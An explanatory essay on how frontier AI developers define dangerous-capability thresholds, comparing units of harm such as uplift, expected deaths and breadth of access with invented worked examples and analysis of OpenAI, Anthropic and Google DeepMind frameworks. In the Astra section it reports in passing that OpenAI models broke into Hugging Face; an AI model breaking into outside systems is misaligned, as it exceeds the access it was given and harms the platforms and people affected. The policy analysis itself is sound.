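# Choosing the unit of harm for dangerous-capability thresholds in AI

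## What a dangerous-capability threshold is and what it counts

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, publish rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. These documents are called frontier safety frameworks. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for Claude models, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for GPT models and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework for Gemini models. Most frameworks base these decisions on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described level of model ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or filters that block dangerous requests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found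 capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks then in print.

A threshold's unit of harm is the quantity a company or lawmaker uses to express the threshold. The unit might be how much a model helps an attacker, how many people an attack would hurt, whether anyone could undo the damage, how fast the damage comes, or how many people gain the ability to cause it. Changing only the unit can reverse the ranking of two risks, so the choice affects which models get extra protection and which are released without it.

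### From threat model to safeguards

A threshold starts with a threat model, an account of how access to an AI model could lead to a disaster. In biology, the usual account is that someone with modest training uses an AI model as a tutor, completes laboratory work they could not otherwise have done, and releases a known pathogen. METR found that the three most common threat models across companies were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which areas of capability to track, including whether the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm.

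The company works backward from the threat model to the ability a model would need before the threat became realistic. Google DeepMind, in the passage METR quotes, looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along a given path. Companies usually describe the ability in a sentence or two of ordinary prose. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it can give "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The help has to go beyond what a novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

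Nobody can test that sentence directly, because that would mean giving novices a model and waiting to see whether they built a weapon. OpenAI instead runs automated tests with scores fixed in advance, called indicative thresholds. A model that reaches one of these scores may have crossed the actual threshold. The biology tests cover sensitive information across five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. They also check whether the model can use tools, such as to order precursor materials online. OpenAI tries to test each model at its most dangerous, with the highest settings, the best supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. If doubt remains, slower and more expensive tests can follow,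 such as attempts at misuse by human experts or studies in a real laboratory.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, then reads the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. OpenAI calls this decision a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and no formula determines it from the scores. The group also recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

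If OpenAI rates a model High for biology, it must have strong security controls in place and protect the model against misuse before outsiders get access. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users closely enough to stop an attacker in time, or admit only people it trusts. A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or if it could engineer a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well, and its written rule is to halt development until it has specified adequate ones.

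The fullest public example of the sequence comes from cybersecurity. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acted before it had proof, pausing some training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of a separate incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

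Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor. In expert-led assessments, it also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and chained them into working attacks. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. Two days later it released Astra with added monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. Crossing the threshold delayed the release and changed its terms but did not prevent it.

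Anthropic has loosened the link between crossing a threshold and what it must do in response. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, the company used to imply that it would pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its promises now vary by threshold. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections, which include automated filters and access controls. For a model capable of high-stakes sabotage, it promises to describe the model's capabilities and how it monitors them.

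One of Anthropic's reasons for the change applies to every AI company. If declaring a threshold crossed brings very burdensome duties or even a pause, the company has an incentive not to declare it. The last step before the safeguards is a judgment by the same company that bears the consequences, so careful wording of the threshold can only partly solve the problem.

### Capability, severity, risk and test scores

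People use "threshold" to mean at least four different things. OpenAI's High level for biology involves, or at least has a place for, each of them.

The capability threshold is the sentence about novices. It describes what a model can do and contains neither a number of victims nor a probability.

The severity bar is the smallest harm that a framework or law counts as severe or catastrophic. For OpenAI that means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The bar helps to explain why OpenAI has a threshold for pathogens and none for burglary, but it does not determine where the threshold is set. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, repeats the sentence about novices almost word for word, even though its severity bar is at least forty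 times lower and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths.

That might not matter for biology, where a successful attack with a contagious agent could clear either bar. It is harder to defend for chemistry, which the same sentence covers, because a chemical attack that killed 60 people would count as severe under one document and fall far short of the bar in the other. Whoever wrote the threshold probably did not calculate it from the bar.

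A risk threshold is the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm. For example, a hypothetical threshold might allow a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Whether a model meets that limit depends on much besides the model, including how many people want to attack and how well the safeguards work.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between a capability threshold and a risk threshold. Suppose ten novices a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. If a model raises each person's chance to one in 100, the yearly probability rises to about 9.6%. If safeguards then keep nine of the ten from getting the model's help, it falls to about 1.9%. The model's capability is the same with or without the safeguards, so both cases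 fall on the same side of a capability threshold. But with a risk threshold of 2% a year, the model would be allowed only with the safeguards.

OpenAI sets no such number for biology. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI refers instead to "acceptable levels" and says it considers both the scale and the probability of harm in deciding what to accept. It has a fair reason for using these phrases in place of a risk threshold, since nobody has good data on how often novices attempt biological attacks or how often they would succeed with help. But this leaves outsiders with no figure to check OpenAI's decisions against.

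The last unit is the test score, which is only a proxy. A model can answer every question about laboratory technique and still be of little use to a beginner with unsteady hands and the wrong equipment. According to OpenAI, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. METR noted that xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks much more heavily than most other developers. When developers do this, the score comes close to being the threshold itself, and outsiders can check the decision more easily, provided they trust the test.

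Some thresholds combine several of these ideas. In version 3.0 of its framework, as METR quotes it, Google DeepMind set its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at giving attackers with low to medium resources help that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is the average harm across all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. This threshold therefore combines an ability, a minimum severity and an implied estimate of likelihood, without a figure for any of them.

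### The frameworks in force

METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind on May 17, 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.

Anthropic revises its policy most often. It published a complete rewrite, version 3.0, in February 2026, changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 in May, and published version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind's current version is 3.1, from April 17, 2026.

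Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 15, 2025, and will probably be replaced soon. On August 18, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching its Critical levels. OpenAI described the change more mildly that day, saying it would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the old thresholds still governed Astra's release in September. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections at each stage from research to public release. As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have replaced version 2.

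These documents began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have since drawn on them. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In the European Union, a code of practice details duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Williams and Freund list New York's RAISE Act among the laws that built on company frameworks.

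Under both the Californian and the European texts, developers still write their own thresholds. OpenAI responded to these laws with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. One company can therefore work with two frameworks at once, and OpenAI's two frameworks have different severity bars.

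### Five candidate units

Uplift is how much the model improves what a person can do compared with a stated baseline, the tools they would have without it. Affected population is the number of people killed, injured or otherwise harmed, or sometimes the amount of money lost instead. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm, or the decision that allowed it, without unbearable expense or sacrifice. Speed of harm is the time from the start of an event until most of its harm is done. Breadth of access is the number of people who gain a dangerous ability because of the model.

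These units are hard to convert into one another because they describe different parts of a risk. Uplift and breadth of access concern likelihood. Uplift raises the chance that a given attempt succeeds, and broader access raises the number of people who could make one. Affected population and reversibility concern consequence, meaning how many people suffer and whether the loss is permanent. Speed affects both likelihood and consequence, because a fast attack gives defenders less time to interrupt it and gives doctors or engineers less time to limit the damage.

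OpenAI's High level for biology is mainly a threshold of uplift, since it requires meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. The word "novice" adds breadth of access, because far more people have a basic technical background than have expert training in virology. The number of victims appears in a footnote that defines severe harm. The threshold's wording doesn't mention speed or reversibility, which OpenAI considers earlier, when it chooses which areas to track. A company that defined its threshold by the number of deaths, or by whether the damage could be repaired, would look for different abilities in its models and need different tests to find them.

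## How a change of unit reorders the same risks

Risk researchers faced the problem of choosing a unit decades before anyone wrote a capability threshold for AI. Their standard example is coal mining in the United States. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell sharply, while accidental deaths per thousand miners rose slightly. Both rates count the same deaths. Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson plotted them in a 1982 book, and the National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* reproduces their charts.

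In *Risk*, a guide to public controversies over hazards, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff attributes the difference to increased productivity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 miners dig 100 million tons of coal in a year and 200 of them die. That is 2 deaths per million tons and 2 deaths per thousand miners. Twenty years later, with better machines, 50,000 miners dig the same amount and 110 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen by 45%, to 1.1, but deaths per thousand miners have risen by 10%, to 2.2. The job has become slightly more dangerous, but fewer miners die per ton because each ton takes half as much labor.

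Total deaths can follow yet another trend. If demand for coal had tripled over the same twenty years, the industry would have employed 150,000 miners, and 330 of them would have died each year. Deaths per ton would still have fallen by 45%, but total deaths would have risen by 65%.

This is a rank reversal, in which two risks swap places only because someone changed the unit. More data on mining accidents wouldn't resolve it, because nobody disputes the data. Crouch and Wilson thought the better measure depended on who was asking. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to look at deaths per ton, and a union leader has reason to look at deaths per worker. Slovic (1999) retold the case in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* and argued that the public should take part in risk assessment as well as in the decisions that follow it.

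### How weights change a ranking

A change of unit can also reorder different technologies over the same period. *The Use of Biomass for Electricity Generation*, a review of health effects, reports that Sovacool and colleagues counted 97 deaths worldwide from accidents in biomass energy production between 1874 and 2014, fewer than for fossil fuels or hydroelectricity. Biomass here includes wood, farm waste and biogas. But per terawatt-hour of energy, biomass had the fourth-highest death rate, below wind, hydroelectricity and solar power but above fossil fuels.

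Sovacool and colleagues used only published documents in English, so they probably missed deaths elsewhere. They also counted accidents but not illness from air pollution, which would count heavily against coal. Choosing which harms to include can reorder the list as easily as choosing between a total and a rate.

In 1984, Fischhoff and two colleagues argued that defining risk is a political act, because any definition expresses someone's values about which bad outcomes matter most. They developed a framework for making those values explicit and applied it to six competing energy technologies. Which technologies came out as riskier depended on the definition.

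Giving some deaths more weight than others can change which risk ranks as worse. Suppose that, for the same amount of electricity, one technology kills eight workers and two members of the public each year, while another kills three workers and five members of the public. If every death counts equally, the first is worse, by ten to eight. If a public death counts three times as much as a worker's, on the grounds that workers accepted the risk and were paid for it, the second is worse, by 18 to 14. The order changes when a public death counts for more than about 1.67 worker deaths.

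Giving every death equal weight is also a choice. The National Academies give the example of a motorcyclist who hits a pedestrian. A simple count of deaths weights the two equally, although only the motorcyclist chose the risk. Measuring lost years of life instead gives more weight to the young. Fischhoff's *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015) similarly separates the ethical judgments analysts make when they set the terms of an analysis from the scientific judgments they make while carrying it out. Choosing a unit is mostly an ethical judgment, so better laboratory studies of what AI models can do will not settle it.

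Leaving a consequence out of a measure of harm gives it a weight of zero. In 1987, two men looking for scrap metal in Brazil opened a capsule of radioactive cesium. According to the National Academies, four people died and 50 needed treatment for contamination. The accident looks small and local by those figures, but the cleanup cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of farm products from the whole state fell by half. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, so it would rank below almost any fatal car crash on a list ordered by deaths. Yet it devastated the company that ran the plant and made nuclear power more expensive to build and operate.

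Fischhoff concludes from this that a definition of risk with only one dimension favors technologies that do harm in many different ways over those that do a lot of one kind of harm. The same would be true of AI capabilities. Suppose one capability causes deaths, financial loss and lasting damage to public institutions, while another causes only deaths. A company that counts only deaths would count just part of the harm from the first capability but all of the harm from the second.

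### A formula for added harm

For AI, it helps to break the harm into parts. When a model helps people do something dangerous, a simple estimate of its effect is:

added harm per year = attempts per year × change in the chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 20 people a year try to build a weapon, a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and each success kills 10,000 people. The added harm is 20 × 0.004 × 10,000, or 800 deaths a year. This is an average over many years, since nobody would die in most years and 10,000 people would occasionally die in a single year.

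Three of the five units correspond to terms in the formula. Breadth of access corresponds to the number of attempts, uplift to the change in the chance of success, and affected population to the harm per success. Speed and reversibility have no terms of their own and matter only through their effect on those three terms.

The formula also assumes that the model changes only the chance of success, but a helpful model might lead more people to try. If the number of attempts in the weapon example doubled to 40, the expected toll would rise from 200 deaths a year without the model to 2,000 with it. The model would then add 1,800 deaths a year instead of 800, even though it gave each attacker the same help.

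A company that sets a threshold in one unit also makes assumptions about the other factors, whether or not it writes them down. Suppose a company will tolerate at most 100 added deaths a year from the weapon capability. To turn that limit into an uplift threshold, it has to divide by the number of attempts a year and the deaths per success: 100 ÷ (20 × 10,000) = 0.0005. The company should then act once a model adds 0.05 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. If the number of attempts rises to 200 a year and the threshold stays the same, a model just under it could add almost 1,000 deaths a year.

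OpenAI's High level for biology has this gap. It includes no estimate of how many novices will try, so a reader can't tell whether the company had ten in mind or 10,000.

### Four capabilities, eight rankings

The size of the effect is easier to see with several capabilities side by side. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Capability A helps novices make a known biological weapon. Capability B helps experts create a new pandemic agent. Few people could attempt this, so there is only one attempt every five years, but a success kills 10 million people. Capability C helps criminals attack services such as hospitals and emergency dispatch. These attacks are common and often work, and each success kills three people on average. Capability D is a chatbot's tendency to reassure users who ought to see a doctor. Nobody is trying to cause harm, so an "attempt" is one person using the chatbot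 for a year and a "success" is that person's death.

| Capability | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Deaths per success | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Known weapon | 20 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 800 |
| B. New pandemic | 0.2 | 1% | 2% | 10 million | 20,000 |
| C. Attacks on services | 2,000 | 10% | 15% | 3 | 300 |
| D. Chatbot habit | 500 million users | 20 per million | 22 per million | 1 | 1,000 |

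We also assume that an attack on services does most of its harm within hours, the known weapon within weeks, the pandemic within months and the chatbot habit over years. The next table ranks the four capabilities by eight units, with 1st as the most dangerous.

| Unit | A. Known weapon | B. New pandemic | C. Attacks on services | D. Chatbot habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift as a ratio | 5 times (1st) | 2 times (2nd) | 1.5 times (3rd) | 1.1 times (4th) |
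| Added chance per attempt, in percentage points | 0.4 (3rd) | 1 (2nd) | 5 (1st) | 0.0002 (4th) |
| Added yearly chance of an event with more than 50 deaths, in percentage points | 7.6 (1st) | 0.2 (2nd) | 0 (joint 3rd) | 0 (joint 3rd) |
| Deaths per event | 10,000 (2nd) | 10 million (1st) | 3 (3rd) | 1 (4th) |
| Expected added deaths per year | 800 (3rd) | 20,000 (1st) | 300 (4th) | 1,000 (2nd) |
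| Added deaths in a typical year | 0 (joint 3rd) | 0 (joint 3rd) | 300 (2nd) | 1,000 (1st) |
| Speed | Weeks (2nd) | Months (3rd) | Hours (1st) | Years (4th) |
| Breadth, as attempts or users per year | 20 (3rd) | 0.2 (4th) | 2,000 (2nd) | 500 million (1st) |

Each capability ranks first on two of the eight units. Reversibility is missing because every harm in the example is a death, which can't be undone. The breadth row applies the definition a little loosely, because the chatbot's users gain no dangerous ability and are themselves the people at risk.

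Two reasonable units can rank the two biological capabilities in opposite orders. By expected deaths, the new pandemic is 25 times as bad as the known weapon. But the known weapon adds about 38 times as much to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people, raising it from 2.0% to 9.5%, while the pandemic raises it from 0.2% to 0.4%. Even with the model's help, there is about a 67% chance that a century would pass without a successful pandemic attack. The average of 20,000 added deaths a year comes entirely from the centuries in which at least one attack succeeds.

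Attacks on services and the chatbot habit score zero on the 50-death unit, however many people they kill in total. The unit has a single-incident rule, so harm must reach the severity bar in one event, and many small harms are not added together. With the model, attacks on services kill 900 people a year instead of 600, but never more than a few at once. Fischhoff mentions a similar pattern in pollution. Harriss and Hohenemser concluded in 1978 that controls on mercury had not reduced the total amount released, because many smaller polluters had replaced a few big ones. A regulator who tracked only the big polluters would have wrongly concluded that the controls had worked.

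Even the two ways of expressing uplift, as a ratio and as an absolute increase, rank the risks differently. The known weapon has the largest ratio because novices almost never succeed on their own, and dividing by a small baseline gives a large ratio. If their chance without the model were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the ratio would rise from 5 to 50, while the added deaths would rise only from 800 to 980 a year. Attacks on services have a modest ratio but the largest absolute increase, because one attempt in 20 succeeds only with the model's help. Anyone reporting uplift trial results therefore has to say which figure they mean.

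These differences would decide which capabilities get safeguards. Consider four rules that a company might plausibly adopt:

- If it acts when a model at least doubles the chance of success, it protects against the known weapon and the new pandemic.
- If it acts when a model adds at least one percentage point to the chance of success, it protects against the new pandemic and attacks on services.
- If it acts when a model adds at least one percentage point to the yearly chance of an event with more than 50 deaths, it protects only against the known weapon.
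- If it acts at 1,000 expected deaths a year, it protects against the new pandemic and the chatbot habit.

Applying one uplift figure to every capability would be especially strange. A model just below the one-point limit could add almost 60 deaths a year through attacks on services, 2,000 through the known weapon, 20,000 through the pandemic and 5 million through the chatbot habit. No company would deliberately choose those four limits. Anyone who writes uplift thresholds therefore has to set a different figure for each capability, and the only sensible way to choose them is to estimate the attempts and the deaths.

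### Is expected deaths simply the right unit?

One might object that the example only shows that most of these units are bad. Expected deaths uses all three factors in the formula, while every other unit in the table leaves out something important. The uplift ratio would be the same whether the weapon killed ten people or 10 million. Deaths in a typical year leaves out rare disasters, which are the main reason for having these thresholds. Expected deaths can also be added up across capabilities. A safeguard that halves the added harm from one capability would save an average of 10,000 lives a year if used against the pandemic and 400 if used against the known weapon. On this view, the correct order is pandemic, chatbot habit, known weapon, attacks on services.

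I find much of this persuasive. It's a good reason not to treat all eight rankings as equally sensible answers to the question of which capability will kill the most people. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework partly takes this approach by referring to expected harm.

But counting expected deaths also involves a value judgment, because it treats one event that kills 10 million people as being as bad as 10 million separate deaths. Fischhoff points out that an average ignores how harm is spread over time, so a technology with a steady yearly toll can get the same score as one that is usually harmless but occasionally causes a catastrophe. He suggests that where averages are inadequate, analysts might also measure how widely casualties vary.

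Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses whether a particle physics experiment could destroy the Earth. For one person, a 2 in 100 million risk of death is tiny, about a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. If an experiment has that same chance of killing everyone at once, the expected toll is 120 deaths, based on the 2000 world population of about six billion. Kent argued that if it would be unacceptable for an experiment to kill that many people with certainty, the risk is unacceptable too. He also thought that expected deaths understate the problem, because rational people are normally averse to risk, so losing N lives at once should count as at least N times as bad as losing one.

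Even slight aversion of this kind changes the ranking. Suppose an event that kills N people counts as N to the power of 1.1 instead of N. An event with 10,000 deaths then counts about 2.5 times as much, and one with 10 million deaths about five times as much. The known weapon's score rises from 800 to about 2,000, which moves it above the chatbot habit at 1,000. The pandemic stays first, at about 100,000. With an exponent of 0.8, which gives less weight to each further death in the same event, the chatbot habit ranks first, the pandemic second at about 800, and the known weapon last.

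Kent's argument isn't decisive. Investors demand a higher return for a risky investment partly because an extra dollar is worth less to them when they are already rich. The same reasoning doesn't obviously apply to lives, since a person's death is no less bad for that person if many others die too. The case for giving extra weight to huge losses has to rest on other grounds, such as the collapse of institutions or the loss of future generations. Whether those grounds justify the extra weight is an ethical question, and using expected deaths as the unit takes a position on it that needs a defense.

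People's reactions do not settle the matter either. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) adapts a scenario from the biologist Robert Sapolsky in which a company's pollution causes three deaths on average. Versions of the scenario feel different depending on how many people share the risk, although the expected number of deaths is the same. The paper's explanation is that people do not take probabilities at face value.

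For instance, suppose people react to a 50% chance of death as if it were 40%, and to a 1% chance as if it were 5%. Three certain deaths feel like three deaths, but the same total risk feels like 2.4 deaths when spread over six people at 50% each, and like 15 when spread over 300 people at 1% each. The least alarming policy is then the middle one, which has no identifiable victims and doesn't put a large population at risk. Someone who doubts that expected deaths capture everything people care about can point to these reactions. Someone who defends the measure can reply that such reactions are why people should do the arithmetic instead of trusting how a risk feels.

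Counting expected deaths also ignores other differences that a reasonable person might think matter. The people who die in attacks on hospitals never chose to be involved, whereas the chatbot's users chose to use it, and many presumably benefit from it. Age also matters if the aim is to save years of life. Suppose the known weapon's victims lose 40 years each and the chatbot's victims lose 30. The weapon then takes 32,000 years of life annually and the chatbot habit 30,000, so their order reverses again.

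Expected deaths is also harder to use in practice because it depends on the numbers people know least about. The pandemic ranks first in the example because of three figures that nobody could check from experience. At the assumed rates, a pandemic attack would succeed about once in 500 years without the model and once in 250 years with it. If experts made an attempt once a century instead of once every five years, the added harm would fall from 20,000 deaths a year to 1,000, the same as the chatbot habit. If the model also raised their chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, the added harm would be 100 deaths a year and the pandemic would rank last. With each of the three figures uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimate could be anywhere from 20 to 20 million deaths a year.

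The chatbot habit is much easier to study. About 10,000 of its users would die each year from the relevant causes anyway, and chance alone would typically change that total by only about 100. An extra 1,000 deaths would stand out, even if it took careful work to show that the chatbot was responsible. A company that relied only on harms it could measure well would therefore concentrate on the chatbot and neglect the pandemic. That would be a bad way to deal with disasters that happen too rarely for anyone to measure them in advance.

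Switching to uplift gives the company something it can test. Researchers can at least approximate how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but they can't measure there how many people will attempt an attack next year. The company still has to decide how much uplift is too much, and that depends on the same unknown numbers of attempts and deaths. So there is a good case for using expected harm to decide which capabilities need thresholds and roughly how strict those should be, and then writing each threshold in a unit that someone can test.

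The company could also publish the assumptions that connect the two. For the known weapon, it could say that it requires safeguards once a model adds 0.05 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, because it expects 20 attempts a year, 10,000 deaths per success and no more than 100 added deaths a year. Each of those figures might be badly wrong, but a biologist who thought 10,000 deaths too low, or an intelligence analyst who expected 200 attempts, could object and work out how much the threshold should change.

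## Uplift as the unit

The three best-known frameworks all use some form of uplift in their thresholds for biological weapons. To measure it, researchers give an AI model to one group of volunteers, give another group only the tools it would have had anyway, and compare the results.

A complete statement of uplift has four parts: who gets the help, what task they attempt, which baseline the comparison uses, and whether the result is a ratio or a difference. "The model triples success" includes only the last part. A complete version might be "Undergraduates with no laboratory experience are three times as likely to grow healthy cells within eight weeks with the model and the internet as with the internet alone." Changing any part can change the number. An experienced technician would gain almost nothing from the same model on the same task, because technicians nearly always succeed at it anyway.

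### Ratios and differences

Call the chance of success without the model p and the chance with it q. The ratio is q ÷ p and the difference is q − p, so:

difference = p × (ratio − 1)

Nobody can work out from the ratio alone how many more attempts will succeed. They also need the baseline chance, p.

Doctors know this as the distinction between relative and absolute risk. A drug that cuts the yearly risk of a stroke from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 halves the risk, while one that cuts it from 20% to 15% reduces it by only a quarter. But if 10,000 people take each drug for a year, the first prevents one stroke and the second prevents 500. Doctors often express the absolute reduction as the number of people they need to treat to prevent one bad outcome, which is 10,000 for the first drug and 20 for the second.

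The same is true of misuse. In the earlier invented example, the known weapon had the largest ratio and attacks on services had the largest difference, although each successful attack on a service did far less harm.

Ratios are still useful for extrapolating from trials to real attacks. Researchers can't observe in a trial how often real attackers succeed, so they have to test an easier task instead. In medicine, relative effects often carry over from one group of patients to another better than absolute effects do. Similarly, if a model triples success on a practice task, it might roughly triple success on the real one, and an analyst could then multiply that ratio by a separate estimate of the real success rate without the model. This is a large assumption, but testing the real task directly is often impossible.

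In the invented weapon example from earlier, a company wanted to act once a model added 0.05 percentage points to a novice's 0.1% chance of success. Detecting a change that small by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would take a trial with about 78,000 people in each group, which nobody will ever run.

Trials use tasks that a fair share of people can finish, often single steps of a longer process. Uplift on one step can differ greatly from uplift on the whole process. A project with ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If a model raises the chance of success on each step to 60%, the project succeeds about six times in 1,000. Volunteers tested on one step would show a 1.2-fold uplift, while uplift on the whole project would be about sixfold. Single-step tests can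 also overstate uplift on the project, since someone who can't do the tenth step will fail even if a model makes success on the other nine certain.

### Three baselines

OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons has no stated baseline. A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

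| Threshold | Who gets the help | Task | Baseline | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| Google, uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Chosen reference scenarios | No generative AI | Enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
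| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | None stated | Enough to "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design a new weapon and use it | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Enough to replace scarce experts |

None of the four includes a number. Google's word "additional" implies a difference, and the other three could mean either a difference or a ratio.

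The choice of baseline affects ratios more than differences. In an invented example, a novice's chance of success is 0.10% with the tools of 2021, 0.12% with everything available today except generative AI, and 0.20% with the best models of 2023. If a new model raises it to 0.60%, the ratio is 6, 5 or 3, depending on the baseline, and the difference is 0.50, 0.48 or 0.40 percentage points. A company that acted at a fivefold increase would act under the first two baselines but not the third, although the three differences are close together.

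The baselines also differ in whether they change over time. OpenAI's is tied to a date, so it stays fixed. Google's has no date, so it rises as ordinary tools improve, for example through better databases or instructional videos, but it never includes a chatbot. The date can also vary within one framework. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI uses its own researchers' productivity in 2024 as the baseline.

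### When rival models become the baseline

A company could instead measure marginal risk, the risk its model adds to a world in which other AI models are already on the market. The gap between this moving baseline and a fixed one can become very large. The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that each new model doubles a novice's chance of success and that the best rival model is always one year behind. The novice's chance with the tools of 2021 stays at 0.1%.

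| Year | Chance with the best rival model | Chance with the company's new model | Uplift over 2021 tools | Uplift over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 8 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 16 times | 2 times |

A company that acts when its model triples a novice's chance of success would act in year 2 if the baseline is fixed. If the baseline moves, the company would never act, even though by year 4 a novice is 16 times as likely to succeed as in 2021.

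The fixed baseline, however, overstates what one company can achieve. If the company holds back its model in year 4 and the rival model has no safeguards, novices will use the rival's. Their chance of success falls from 1.6% to 0.8%, and nothing the company does alone will bring it back to 0.1%. After a few more years, even mediocre models would cross a threshold with a 2021 baseline, so it would no longer help anyone decide which models need the most attention.

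OpenAI and Google deal with this in two stages. They use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, then can take other companies' models into account when deciding how to respond. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

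The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only requires OpenAI to be slightly more protective than the least careful company. If a rival's safeguards stop 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle go from stopping 90% to stopping 30% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because OpenAI's change adds less risk when help is easier to get from the rival. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that judgment.

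Google attaches fewer conditions. In deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Under its framework, if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, the risk added by Google's own release "is likely low". Google can use similar reasoning to choose weaker security against theft of the model. It does not promise to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of the other company.

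Anthropic gives the fullest defense of this way of thinking. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

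Anthropic also promises to report absolute risk, meaning the total risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own marginal contribution is small. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. These rules make a marginal argument more visible and harder to use casually, but they do not set a level of absolute risk at which Anthropic would stop.

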